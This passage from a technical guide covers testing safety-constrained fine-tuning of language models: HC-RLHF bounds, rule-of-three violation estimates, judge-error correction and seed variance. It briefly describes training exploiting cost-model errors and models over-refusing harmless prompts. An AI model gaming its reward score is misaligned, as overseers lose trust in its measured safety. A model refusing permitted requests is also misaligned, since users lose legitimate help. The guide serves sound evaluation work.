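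The finished model then needs to be compared with both the reference model, which shows how much harm there was to begin with, and a plainly fine-tuned model, which shows how much harm and how much learning the same data produce without a defence. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, gives the plain run the same number of training steps as the defended one. Otherwise the defended model could look safer just because it trained less.

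Harm and task accuracy should be reported together, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison of defences. Seth and colleagues tested one repair, SCRUB, that left a model that solved no school maths problems, and a safety test alone would have missed this.

The harmful score can also stay the same while the worst answers get worse. In Entesari and Fazlyab's maths test on Qwen-3.5-9B, their filter held the score, which is the share of answers above the judge's cut-off, at 55%, the same as for the reference model. But the 90th percentile of the judge's harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the judge rated the worst answers as more likely to be harmful. That percentile varied by about 0.06 between runs, so some of the rise may be noise.

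One set of safety prompts is not enough, because results can vary widely between sets. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, both public safety tests. General tests may also miss harms specific to the product. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts about fair lending, however, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These last two percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, so they point to a possible problem but give only a rough estimate of its size.

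A model that refuses everything would pass all of these safety tests. The developer therefore also needs to test the model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and should report the refusal rate on them separately from the safety score.

### Why a limit met in training can fail later

Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint covers a fixed set of prompts with fixed safe answers. A model can keep those answers likely and still give harmful answers to other prompts. They suggest scoring the model's own answers during training instead, but the constraint would then depend on the scoring model.

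Training can exploit errors in a cost model, such as those Pandit and colleagues found in the one used in Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern, called over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps improving while quality, as measured by human evaluation or held-out tests, eventually falls.

A check on the constraint is more informative when it uses a different judge and different prompts from those used in training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The cost model used in training rated 97% of answers safe for a version that focused on the worst cases, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The two models were nearly tied when GPT-4o-mini judged their answers to HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. It rated the new model's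 answer less harmful in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied.

Noise in small safety batches can also let a model drift over its limit. Later fine-tuning can undo a constraint that held, as fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, so the developer has to repeat the test after every update.

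### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes a held-out test part of the training method. Its method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set. It trains a candidate model on the first set under a deliberately cautious limit:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the limit the developer actually wants. K grows as the batches or the safety-test set get smaller, because small samples give less reliable averages. It also includes a margin because training checks the cost on the same data many times, which can make the model look safer than it is. With batches of 128 answers, 4,000 test prompts and the paper's settings, K is about 0.5, so the average cost must stay at least half a standard deviation below the limit. A multiplier enforces this requirement, as in Safe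 RLHF.

The candidate then answers the m prompts in the safety-test set, and HC-RLHF computes an upper bound on its true average cost:

U = average cost + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the measured costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For an allowed failure probability δ of 0.1, t is about 1.28. If U ≤ τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model or collect more data.

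Suppose the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 10 and there are 4,000 test prompts. A candidate with an average cost of −0.5 has an upper bound of −0.3 and passes. One with an average of −0.1 has an upper bound of +0.1 and fails, although its measured average meets the limit. With only 100 test prompts, the first candidate would have an upper bound of about +0.8 and would also fail.

HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ. The share of returned models that are unsafe can be much higher. With δ = 0.1, if every candidate in 100 runs were slightly over the limit, about ten might pass, and all ten would be unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A developer who tests ten unsafe candidates, each on fresh prompts, could have up to a 65% chance of accepting at least one. Dividing δ by the planned number of attempts keeps that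 chance at or below the original δ.

The t-test also assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of prompts. The researchers offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality that assumes only that costs are bounded, but its upper bound is usually looser. Both versions assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, so the guarantee no longer applies if attackers find new wordings.

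The guarantee covers only the average of the cost model's scores, so it doesn't correct that model's mistakes or limit the worst cases. It's also unclear what the limit means, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. In later work, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a cost model on rankings, and the language model's average cost was about zero before any safety training. If the same was true in HC-RLHF, a limit of zero would require only that the language model get no worse.

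The experiments support the method but are a weak test of it. With Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, none of 30 runs returned an unsafe model, but every candidate passed the safety test, so the runs did not show that the test can reject an unsafe one. With Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers ran each method once at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF's cautious training limit probably explains much of this difference, and a developer could add a similar margin to Safe RLHF by lowering its limit.

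### What zero violations in 300 prompts shows

A simpler test counts violations instead of averaging costs. Suppose a model answers 300 independent prompts with no violations. If its true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the result supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts:

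| Prompts with no violations | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to its own results. An earlier version reported no violations in 50 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate as high as about 6%, so the researchers reran the experiments with 500 trials. By the same rule, HC-RLHF's 30 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 10%, just enough to match its guarantee.

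A model can meet a limit on the test set even though its true rate is above the limit. If the limit is 2% and the model complies with six of 300 harmful requests, its measured rate is exactly 2%, but its true rate could be almost 4%. We could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% only if the model complied with at most one of the 300 requests.

The prompts also have to be independent draws from the kind of requests the developer cares about. Thirty rewordings of each of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 different requests. Finding no violations on ordinary prompts is also little evidence that the constraint holds against jailbreaks.

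The calculation assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it catches only 80%, the bound for 300 clean prompts rises from 1% to 1.25%, and if it catches half, the bound rises to 2%. When the judge does flag some answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that amounts to

true rate = (m − f) / (c − f)

where m is the share of answers flagged, c is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If a judge with c = 0.80 and f = 0.05 flags 10% of answers, the estimated true rate is 6.7%.

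People have to label a sample of answers to estimate c and f, and the final margin of error should include the uncertainty in those estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited test prompts. A judge that generally agrees with people still needs this check. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that uncorrected scores can produce many false differences between models even when standard measures of agreement are high.

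### How much scores vary between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores change for reasons unrelated to a defence. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca and Dolly instruction datasets. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds, which set the random choices in training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 versions on 440 harmful prompts, including versions from a further experiment.

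In the most extreme case, Llama complied with either 73% or 82% of the harmful requests after four passes through Dolly with the same data and settings, depending only on the seed. Scores also changed when Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on a single model with some randomness in its answers, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

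Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped, so a study with one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. The content of the training answers mattered much more. Llama was far less harmful after training on its own answers to the same questions than after training on the original answers.

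Every fine-tuning run on the original datasets still made these models more harmful, so the variation doesn't cast doubt on the main effect, but it does make small differences between defences less reliable. A range of nine points over five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about four points. Two single runs of the same recipe would then differ by more than four points about half the time. Even with five runs of each method, the margin of error on the difference between their averages would be nearly six points. Most settings vary less, but even there a gain of two or three points from single runs is weak evidence.

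The usual error bar reflects only the number of test questions. It leaves out variation between training runs, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found was about twice as large as that error bar. Small test sets add further uncertainty. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared defences on ten harmful prompts, with one run each, and found refusal rates of 50% and 20%. If both defences were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

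Fraser and colleagues suggest that researchers with limited budgets run one model with five seeds rather than five models with one seed each. A developer releasing one model must test that model, since a good average over other seeds doesn't make it safe. The other seeds show whether the training recipe is likely to work next time.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
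|---|---|---|
| The multiplier keeps swinging up and down | Its step size is too large, or the updates need damping | A smaller step size or an optimistic correction |
| The multiplier keeps rising | No model can meet the limit, or some labels are wrong | Check the labels and estimate the lowest reachable cost |
| Harm is low, but the model hasn't learned the task | The defence blocks useful changes too | Compare with plain fine-tuning, then loosen the restriction or correct gradients instead |
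| The average is good, but the worst cases are bad | Safe answers offset unsafe ones | Penalise only violations, or limit the share of bad answers |
| The limit holds on training prompts but not on new ones | The model has fitted a fixed set of prompts | Use more varied prompts and score the model's own answers |
| The cost model rates answers safe, but people disagree | Training has exploited the cost model's errors | Label recent answers and retrain the cost model |
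| Harm is low, but the model refuses harmless requests | Training rewards refusing anything that sounds dangerous | Add harmless prompts and a limit on over-refusal |
| Harm matches the reference model but is still high | The limit preserves the reference model's faults | Start from a safer model or set an absolute limit |
| General safety tests look fine, but the product fails | The tests don't cover the product's own risks | Write test prompts for that use |
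| The ranking of methods changes with the seed | The difference is no larger than the noise | Run more seeds and use more prompts |
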